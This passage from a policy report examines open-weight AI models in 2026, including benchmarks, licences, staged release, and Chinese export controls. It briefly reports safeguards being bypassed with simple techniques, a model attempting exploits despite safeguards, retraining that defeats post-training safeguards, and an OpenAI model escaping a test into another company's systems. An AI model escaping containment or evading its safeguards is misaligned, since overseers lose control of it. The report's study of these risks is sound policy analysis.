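| Mistral Large 4 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | 49.7 | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 45.6 | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (closed) | 69.5 | 71.3 | 85.3 |

The AutomationBench scores come from an independent leaderboard, and Amazon ran the other two tests itself. In all the results Amazon published, Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on Amazon's three private tests but lost on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon considers the private tests more objective because it keeps their data out of training. But it drew the tasks from its own businesses, and a model it designed for such work should do well on them. Either way, Ergo is close enough to K3.1 Pro that many firms could choose between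 them for other reasons.

Mistral, a French company, released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October and called it the best open-weight model for coding. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 41% and GLM-5.3 scored 40% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. In Amazon's runs, Large 4 scored 30.1% and GLM-5.3 scored 36.9%. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 63.3%, but Moonshot hadn't yet published its weights when Mistral made its comparison. *Mistral Large 4* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, also places the model behind the best open models from China.

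Ergo can compete on price. Amazon's cloud service charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo*). DeepSeek's peak price for a million output tokens from V4-Pro is a little under $4. On its private coding test, Amazon found that Ergo cost $1.41 per task, against $1.58 for K3.1 Pro, and took about a third less time. Firms that run Ergo themselves may not do as well, because it works best on Amazon's own chips. *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easily companies will be able to run it on their own equipment at first.

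The allied licences are fairly permissive, but no more so than the most permissive Chinese ones. Paul reports that users may run, alter and redistribute Ergo, even in commercial products, if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. According to KIberblick, Mistral's licence is free unless a company sells hosting of the model. Moonshot's terms for K3 are similar. DeepSeek's MIT licence for V4-Pro has neither restriction.

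### What users would gain by switching

Suppose an Estonian ministry replaces a Chinese model with Mistral Large 4. Unlike a Chinese developer, Mistral doesn't have to follow Beijing's rules on content, and it says it trained the model on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU. The ministry should still test the model for slant in Estonian, since models from other countries can be biased too.

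The risk of deliberate sabotage probably falls as well, because a French company has much less reason to plant a backdoor for China. Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch in Europe, with a clear record of its origins. But anyone can put poisoned pages on the web, and Mistral may collect them as easily as DeepSeek does. Outsiders would need the training data to check for such pages. Switzerland's public universities published the training data for their Apertus model in 2025, but Apertus has 70 billion parameters and is far less capable than Ergo.

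A firm that switches suppliers can still become dependent on the new one. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, compares free Chinese weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese telecoms companies used to enter African markets. The weights are of little use without the surrounding technology, which can tie a customer to its supplier. A firm that builds its systems around Ergo on Amazon's chips could become similarly tied to an American company.

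Even a model from an allied company may contain Chinese parts. CNAS researchers have counted 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclosed their methods, 23 used an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift newsletter by one of the researchers. A model built on Qwen may have inherited Qwen's faults.

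### An equally useful tool for attackers

Mistral advertises Large 4 to defenders, citing a score of 51% on an index of how well models find, reproduce and repair software flaws. Attackers also need to find and reproduce flaws.

Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 87% for GLM-5.3. Such figures are risky to rely on, because Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of its simulated tests, and K3 tried to write exploits for British and American testers despite its safeguards.

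The harm an allied open model adds depends on what attackers can already download. A criminal gains little from a model released after an equally capable Chinese one, but a model that is better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model gives attackers an ability they would otherwise have had to wait for. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes the similar point that restrictions do little good if people can get the same ability elsewhere.

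Allied developers could therefore limit the added risk by competing on features that don't help attackers, such as the range of languages covered, resistance to hijacking, and technical support. Their models would still need to be good at general coding, which is hard to separate from hacking. Before each release, a government institute could compare the new model's hacking ability with that of the best open-weight model already available. Amazon's published scores for Ergo don't include a hacking test, so they don't show whether Ergo gives attackers more capability than earlier open-weight models did.

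### Safer ways to release a model

A developer can first offer a model through its own service, where it can still correct problems, and publish the weights later. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security experts and government authorities. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and its Terminal-Bench score had risen from 28% to 41% by the time Mistral published the weights. Anyone who had tested only the preview would have examined a noticeably weaker model. It would be better to finish training, test the final weights and then publish them unchanged.

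Three weeks is also short for defenders, since companies typically take about three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting. Staged release can help catch a serious danger before publication, but it doesn't make the weights safer afterwards.

Removing dangerous material before training may have a more lasting effect. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks.

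The method has a large gap, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt. An agent with a search engine could find some of it. A state could also do far more retraining than the researchers tried. The method suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave papers on making viruses more dangerous out of the training data without much harm to a coding assistant, but a model that can't recognise a security flaw would write worse code.

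Amodei mentions another possibility, modular training, on which Anthropic has worked with the company AE Studio. This method collects risky knowledge in a separate part of the weights, which the developer can then delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it in *Beyond Data Filtering* by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took about seven times as much retraining as it did after a common method of making a finished model forget. This is promising, but Ergo and Large 4 are thousands of times larger than the model tested.

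Safeguards that developers add after training have a worse record. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) examined several that were meant to withstand retraining and found that small changes in how an attacker retrained the model sometimes defeated them. A developer's own tests can therefore make a safeguard look much stronger than it is, so an outside team should try to break it before governments rely on it.

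### Three proposals

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a bargain with the leading American laboratories. The laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so they can work together against distillation and other threats. Any laboratory that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models had passed independent risk tests. Releases are now occasional and voluntary, and a regular schedule would let companies plan around future American models.

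The bargain would need a strict definition of "capable". If a laboratory met its commitment by releasing models a year behind its best, those models would be well behind Chinese ones, which trail by four to eight months. But releasing a more recent model would give rivals the weights of one the laboratory may still be selling, so laboratories might decide that the antitrust protection isn't worth it.

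The Centre for Future Generations proposes a graded approach based on how dangerous a model is. A developer could release a model's weights only with credible evidence that it could manage the risks. Safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods, and models that posed a credible threat would stay closed or be offered with limited access. This approach best fits the evidence that releasing weights is irreversible, but it binds only those who accept it. If Europe held back a model that a Chinese company then matched and published, European users would have lost a supplier without becoming much safer. The approach works better for abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

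On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, as described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In response, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) considers what a Chinese retreat from open weights would mean for countries that want control over their own AI. They could keep the models they had downloaded, but would need a new source of better ones.

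If Chinese developers pulled back from open releases, the Manhattan Institute's case for regular American releases would be stronger. The Centre for Future Generations' tests would also matter more, because an allied model could then be the best one available to attackers.

Allies could combine these proposals, using the graded tests to decide which models are safe enough to publish and the safe harbour or public money to make sure somebody publishes them.

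### Independence from Washington too

Many allied governments want an alternative to American suppliers as well as Chinese ones. In June 2026, Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence and promised access without borders, according to Lawfare. The city government of Rio de Janeiro then published a model built on Qwen, and Japan's Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare describes all three as responses to Washington, but Z.ai must have been developing its model before the order, which probably affected its marketing more than its plans.

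Saif Khan, a former American official, expects the new calls for AI sovereignty to make much of the world somewhat more likely to choose Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). But the Centre for Future Generations warns Europeans that adopting Chinese models uncritically only replaces one dependency with another.

An American open-weight model would solve part of this problem. A bank in Warsaw with its own copy of Ergo could keep using it whatever the US government decided. The bank would still depend on Amazon for the next version, and the US government could press Amazon not to publish it. European models aren't fully independent either. Mistral used about 4,000 Nvidia chips to train Large 4, and the US government controls their export.

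### Paying for models together

Building a good open-weight model is a best-shot effort, since one model can serve every ally. That also gives each government a reason to wait for another to pay. Suppose a competitive model costs €1 billion a year to develop and keep up to date, and is worth €300 million a year to each of five countries. None would fund it alone, but together they would get €1.5 billion of benefits a year for €1 billion, a net gain of €500 million a year.

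A group like this could afford the computing for a single model. Franzen reports that Large 4 took roughly two months to train. At an assumed €4 per chip per hour, 4,000 chips would cost about €23 million over 60 days. Failed experiments, staff and data add much more, and the developer has to train another model within months to keep up.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) suggests that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, to be paid only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. This promise would make it easier for developers to raise money from investors, some of whom doubt that a company can profit from free weights. Some developers already raise money without such help, including Reflection, which raised $2 billion in 2025, according to State of AI.

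Allies would have little reason to contribute to a prize that only American companies could win. If developers from every contributing country could compete, Mistral and Cohere would have a chance, and the group could require support for its members' languages. The group might also do better to fund two winners, because relying on a single supplier would recreate the dependence that members wanted to escape.

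Hedlin also proposes that closed laboratories sell American open-model developers the right to train on their models' answers. If OpenAI or Anthropic sold the same right to European, Canadian and Asian developers, smaller laboratories could catch up sooner and with less computing power. The closed laboratories would be helping competitors, so they would probably charge a high price or ask governments to pay part of it.

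Europe already shares computing through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools money from the EU and participating countries, including some outside the EU, to buy supercomputers and divide time on them. A wider allied version could reserve part of that time for training open models and testing whether their safeguards hold up. Members would have to agree beforehand on who may stop a release. Giving every member a veto would let one government block a model for commercial or diplomatic reasons, but if no member had one, a country that found a serious danger in the final tests could not stop the others from publishing the weights.

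## Whether China would limit its own releases

Allied governments can attach conditions to the open models they fund, but only the developer, such as Moonshot or Z.ai, or the Chinese government can stop the release of a Chinese model's weights. Each has reasons to hold back the most dangerous models, but so far the reasons to publish have usually outweighed them.

### What Beijing gains from open weights

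Publishing weights partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). A company without enough chips to serve millions of foreign customers can still reach them if they run the model on someone else's computers. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to published models, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

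Openness also helps win trust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company had to publish its models to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API".

The Chinese state gains influence from open releases. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries with AI. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists prestige among five reasons for China's strategy, along with undercutting the revenue of American laboratories.

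Cheung and Wang add a security reason for open release. Chinese ministries, banks and military units that hold a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. But Beijing could give these institutions the weights without publishing them, so they could keep this benefit under a ban on open release.

### What might change its mind

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the risk of dissidents using open models against the Communist Party is unlikely to make Beijing stop releasing them, although some observers expect it to. Chinese platforms check their users' identities and monitor what they post, and the strongest models need very expensive hardware. Webster thinks Beijing would more plausibly act over attacks on Chinese computer systems, or over evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.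 A disaster traced to a Chinese model would also damage China's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did.

An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing models changes little for China's security. The engineer argued that most people lack the computers to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough computers, already has better models. This may be true of foreign spies, but it is less convincing about criminals. A fairly unskilled attacker used one of DeepSeek's cheaper models to break into South Korean banks, and a poorly defended bank in Shanghai would be no harder to break into.

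Beijing may also think it can safely wait before limiting releases. American laboratories usually reach a dangerous ability first, so Chinese officials can see what goes wrong and block the next open release if they have to. Webster has heard this argument from several Chinese experts. But the misuse of closed models is a poor guide to how open ones will be misused. An American developer can close a criminal's account after the first attack, so the worst misuse might appear only after a Chinese company has published a similar open model.

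### Xi's speech

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping spoke at Shanghai's World AI Conference. He urged his audience to use a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open source, according to the magazine The Wire China. Many commentators concluded that China had committed itself to open weights.

Webster reads the speech differently. Xi set out four views on AI, of which openness was the first and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. Officials would step in only when a risk they couldn't reduce in other ways outweighed the economic and diplomatic benefits.

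Xi's wording also leaves him plenty of room to limit releases. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in the Australian magazine The Strategist, points out that he used a slogan from 2017, "open source and openness", which also covers research, data and software. In March, the state news agency Xinhua applied it to chip designs. China could therefore keep its strongest models closed and still claim to follow the slogan.

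Companies may limit releases before the government does. Moonshot's technicians said their research team preferred open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Alibaba kept some of its best Qwen models closed earlier in 2026, then announced two days after Xi's speech that Qwen3.8 would be open. The Strategist attributes the decision to the speech. Webster notes that Alibaba also began to seek a share of the revenue from companies that host the model, so it may simply have found a way to make money from an open model.

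### The powers Beijing already has

China's rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public inside the country. The government controls technology exports through a catalogue of what companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020, it added recommendation algorithms to this catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

In the summer of 2026, officials from China's Commerce Ministry began discussing limits on AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The proposals covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, according to Fortune (2026). Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. The talks followed Washington's order of 12 June against Anthropic, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls an unprecedented use of export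 controls. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted a similar power over dangerous models.

The draft of 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. The Commerce Ministry's published answers to reporters explain how it would treat different ways of taking a model abroad:

| What goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
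|---|---|
| Answers through an app, website or programming interface | No control |
| Small models that run on a customer's own device | No control |
| Technology that is already public | No control |
| Restricted AI technology released as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| A restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A restricted model installed elsewhere abroad | Licence required |
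| AI that generates and varies malicious code by itself | Export banned |

Open release is therefore treated leniently. But the list would also restrict AI that helps to find software flaws and ban AI that creates malicious code, and a strong general model can do both. Officials could read the ban narrowly, so that it covers only specialised hacking tools, or broadly enough to block the release of GLM-5.3's successor.

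The draft is least strict about hosted services, which send foreign users' data to China. A Dutch regulator would worry more about those services than about a copy of a model running on a server in Rotterdam.

The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) announced the draft in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which already requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies and to name the recipient, country and purpose. A company can do this for a sale to a buyer in Jakarta, but not for a public file, because it can't list the future users. The requirement has not been much of an obstacle so far. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open release and foreign licensing within a week. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro about two weeks later.

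### What GLM-5.3's two weeks achieved

In July, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the South China Morning Post that China might find open models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026). Within weeks, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, after holding them back for two weeks of security tests.

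The delay gave Z.ai's selected security partners a short head start. It did little for anyone else, since most companies need far longer than two weeks to patch their systems. Anthropic later got past the published model's safeguards with simple techniques, so the delay did not make the model hard to misuse either. CAISI published its assessment almost three weeks after the weights came out, too late to influence the release.

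Its main value is as a precedent, because a leading Chinese developer publicly accepted that a model's hacking ability can be a reason to delay publication. But Z.ai ran the process and chose when to end it. The Commerce Ministry had discussed limits with the company that summer, though it is unclear whether the ministry had any part in the decision.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump hosted Xi in Washington on 24 September 2026, shortly after the two countries held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

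Accounts of the outcome differ. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports an agreement to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes only a promise to keep talking and to discuss such a channel, and quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". ABC's account is probably more accurate, because CBS News also reports an agreement to set up the channel.

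The reported results of the meeting include no commitment on open weights. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) had described the spread of open-weight models as a problem for the two leaders, but the accounts don't show that they discussed it.

An incident channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped from a test and got into a Chinese company's systems, as an OpenAI model did with Hugging Face's, a quick call from Washington could keep Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for a state attack. But a call after an incident involving an open-weight model would come too late to stop the model's release. America's allies would hear a Chinese warning only if Washington passed it on.

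### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

The proposed subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. None is specifically about publishing weights. Human oversight would not help much against a criminal with a downloaded model, because the criminal is the one controlling it. Disclosure and independent checks are more promising. G20 members could agree that developers should report a model's dangerous abilities and let outsiders test it before release.

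The G20 works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could keep anything firm out of its statements, which are not binding. But Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and several European countries would take part, which they did not in September.

### What a limited agreement could contain

A country that publishes a dangerous model bears only part of the harm. Suppose that a release is worth $b$ to China, that the expected harm worldwide is $H$, and that China would suffer a share $s$ of it. Acting alone, Beijing has a reason to stop the release only if

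$$s \times H > b$$

Suppose a release is worth €1 billion to China and €1 billion to users elsewhere, but its expected harm is €4 billion, a fifth of it in China. China's share of the harm is €0.8 billion, so it gains €0.2 billion by allowing the release, while the rest of the world loses €2.2 billion. Both sides would be better off if other countries offered China something worth more than €0.2 billion to hold the model back, as long as the offer cost them less than €2.2 billion.

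If the expected harm were €40 billion, China's own share would be €8 billion, and Beijing should stop the release even without an agreement. This suggests pandemic viruses are a better place to start than hacking. The October draft supports this, because it would ban exports of certain technologies involving disease-causing microbes. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar whose work Cheung and Wang describe, wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons.

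Another Chinese scholar, Chen Bing of Nankai University, has proposed three tiers of rules for releasing models. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic models, but frontier models would need a security review and the most sensitive models would generally have to stay closed. His proposal resembles the graded release that the Centre for Future Generations recommends for Europe, though neither is law. China's Commerce Ministry has offered talks with other countries on the spread of AI technology and loss of control over it.

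An agreement could start with four promises:

| Promise | How others could check it | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test the strongest models before publishing weights | Repeat the tests on the published weights | That the developer reported its own results in full |
| Give notice of dangerous abilities some weeks before release | Compare the date of the notice with the release | Nothing about models that stay closed |
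| Do not publish models that give serious help with biological weapons | Watch download sites and test new models | That nobody shares the weights privately |
| Report serious incidents | Compare the reports with those of victims and security firms | That no incident stayed hidden |

Published weights are unusually easy to check, because every government can examine the same file. A developer could register a hash of the finished weights on the day testing begins. After release, anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the company had published the version it tested. If Mistral had done this with Large 4, the hashes would have shown that the model changed after the preview.

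Test results are harder to compare, as Japan's misleading first score for GLM-5.3 showed. If a Chinese tester had reported that score to Washington, American officials might well have suspected the tester of lying. The governments would have to agree on the settings as well as the tests, and share the records of each run when results differed. They could leave the most dangerous biological questions out of this exchange, since the questions themselves might reveal dangerous information.

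### The case against expecting much

If Beijing limited open releases, it would give up a strategy that wins customers for Chinese companies and weakens American laboratories' pricing power. Chinese officials could also reasonably suspect that a limit on open models was meant to protect OpenAI and Anthropic. A limit that applied equally to Amazon's and Mistral's open models would look fairer. But according to Mills, Trump said after the summit that he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulation of advanced AI, so Washington is not a willing treaty partner either.

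A Chinese retreat from open release could also have drawbacks for allies. If Beijing kept a dangerous model closed but supplied it to friendly governments, CAISI and AISI couldn't download and test it. The Commerce Ministry has already promised easier technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. An agreement between two governments also wouldn't bind developers in a third country. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would hardly stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere. The same would be true of restricting Chinese developers once other countries catch up.

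Pressure from allied governments may make agreement harder. In July, when the United States accused Moonshot of distilling American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Lawfare reports. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Chip controls may also strengthen Chinese companies' motive to publish their models. Webster links China's openness to its shortage of computing power, as do Cheung and Wang. A company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia has more reason to let foreign customers run its models themselves.

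The events of 2026 don't show that pressure prevents talks, however. American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July and three agencies published their accusations on 8 September, yet Xi still came to Washington two weeks later. Washington could also offer to relax its controls in return for a promise on open weights, but it would be giving up a measure that slows every new Chinese model for a promise that Beijing could abandon at any time.

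Notice before release would be the easiest promise to try, since no company would have to give up a model. Allied governments could start without Beijing by asking Amazon, Mistral and other developers at home to register hashes and give a month's notice of dangerous abilities, and by inviting Z.ai to do the same. Z.ai has already delayed one release by two weeks, so asking for four would not be a large step.
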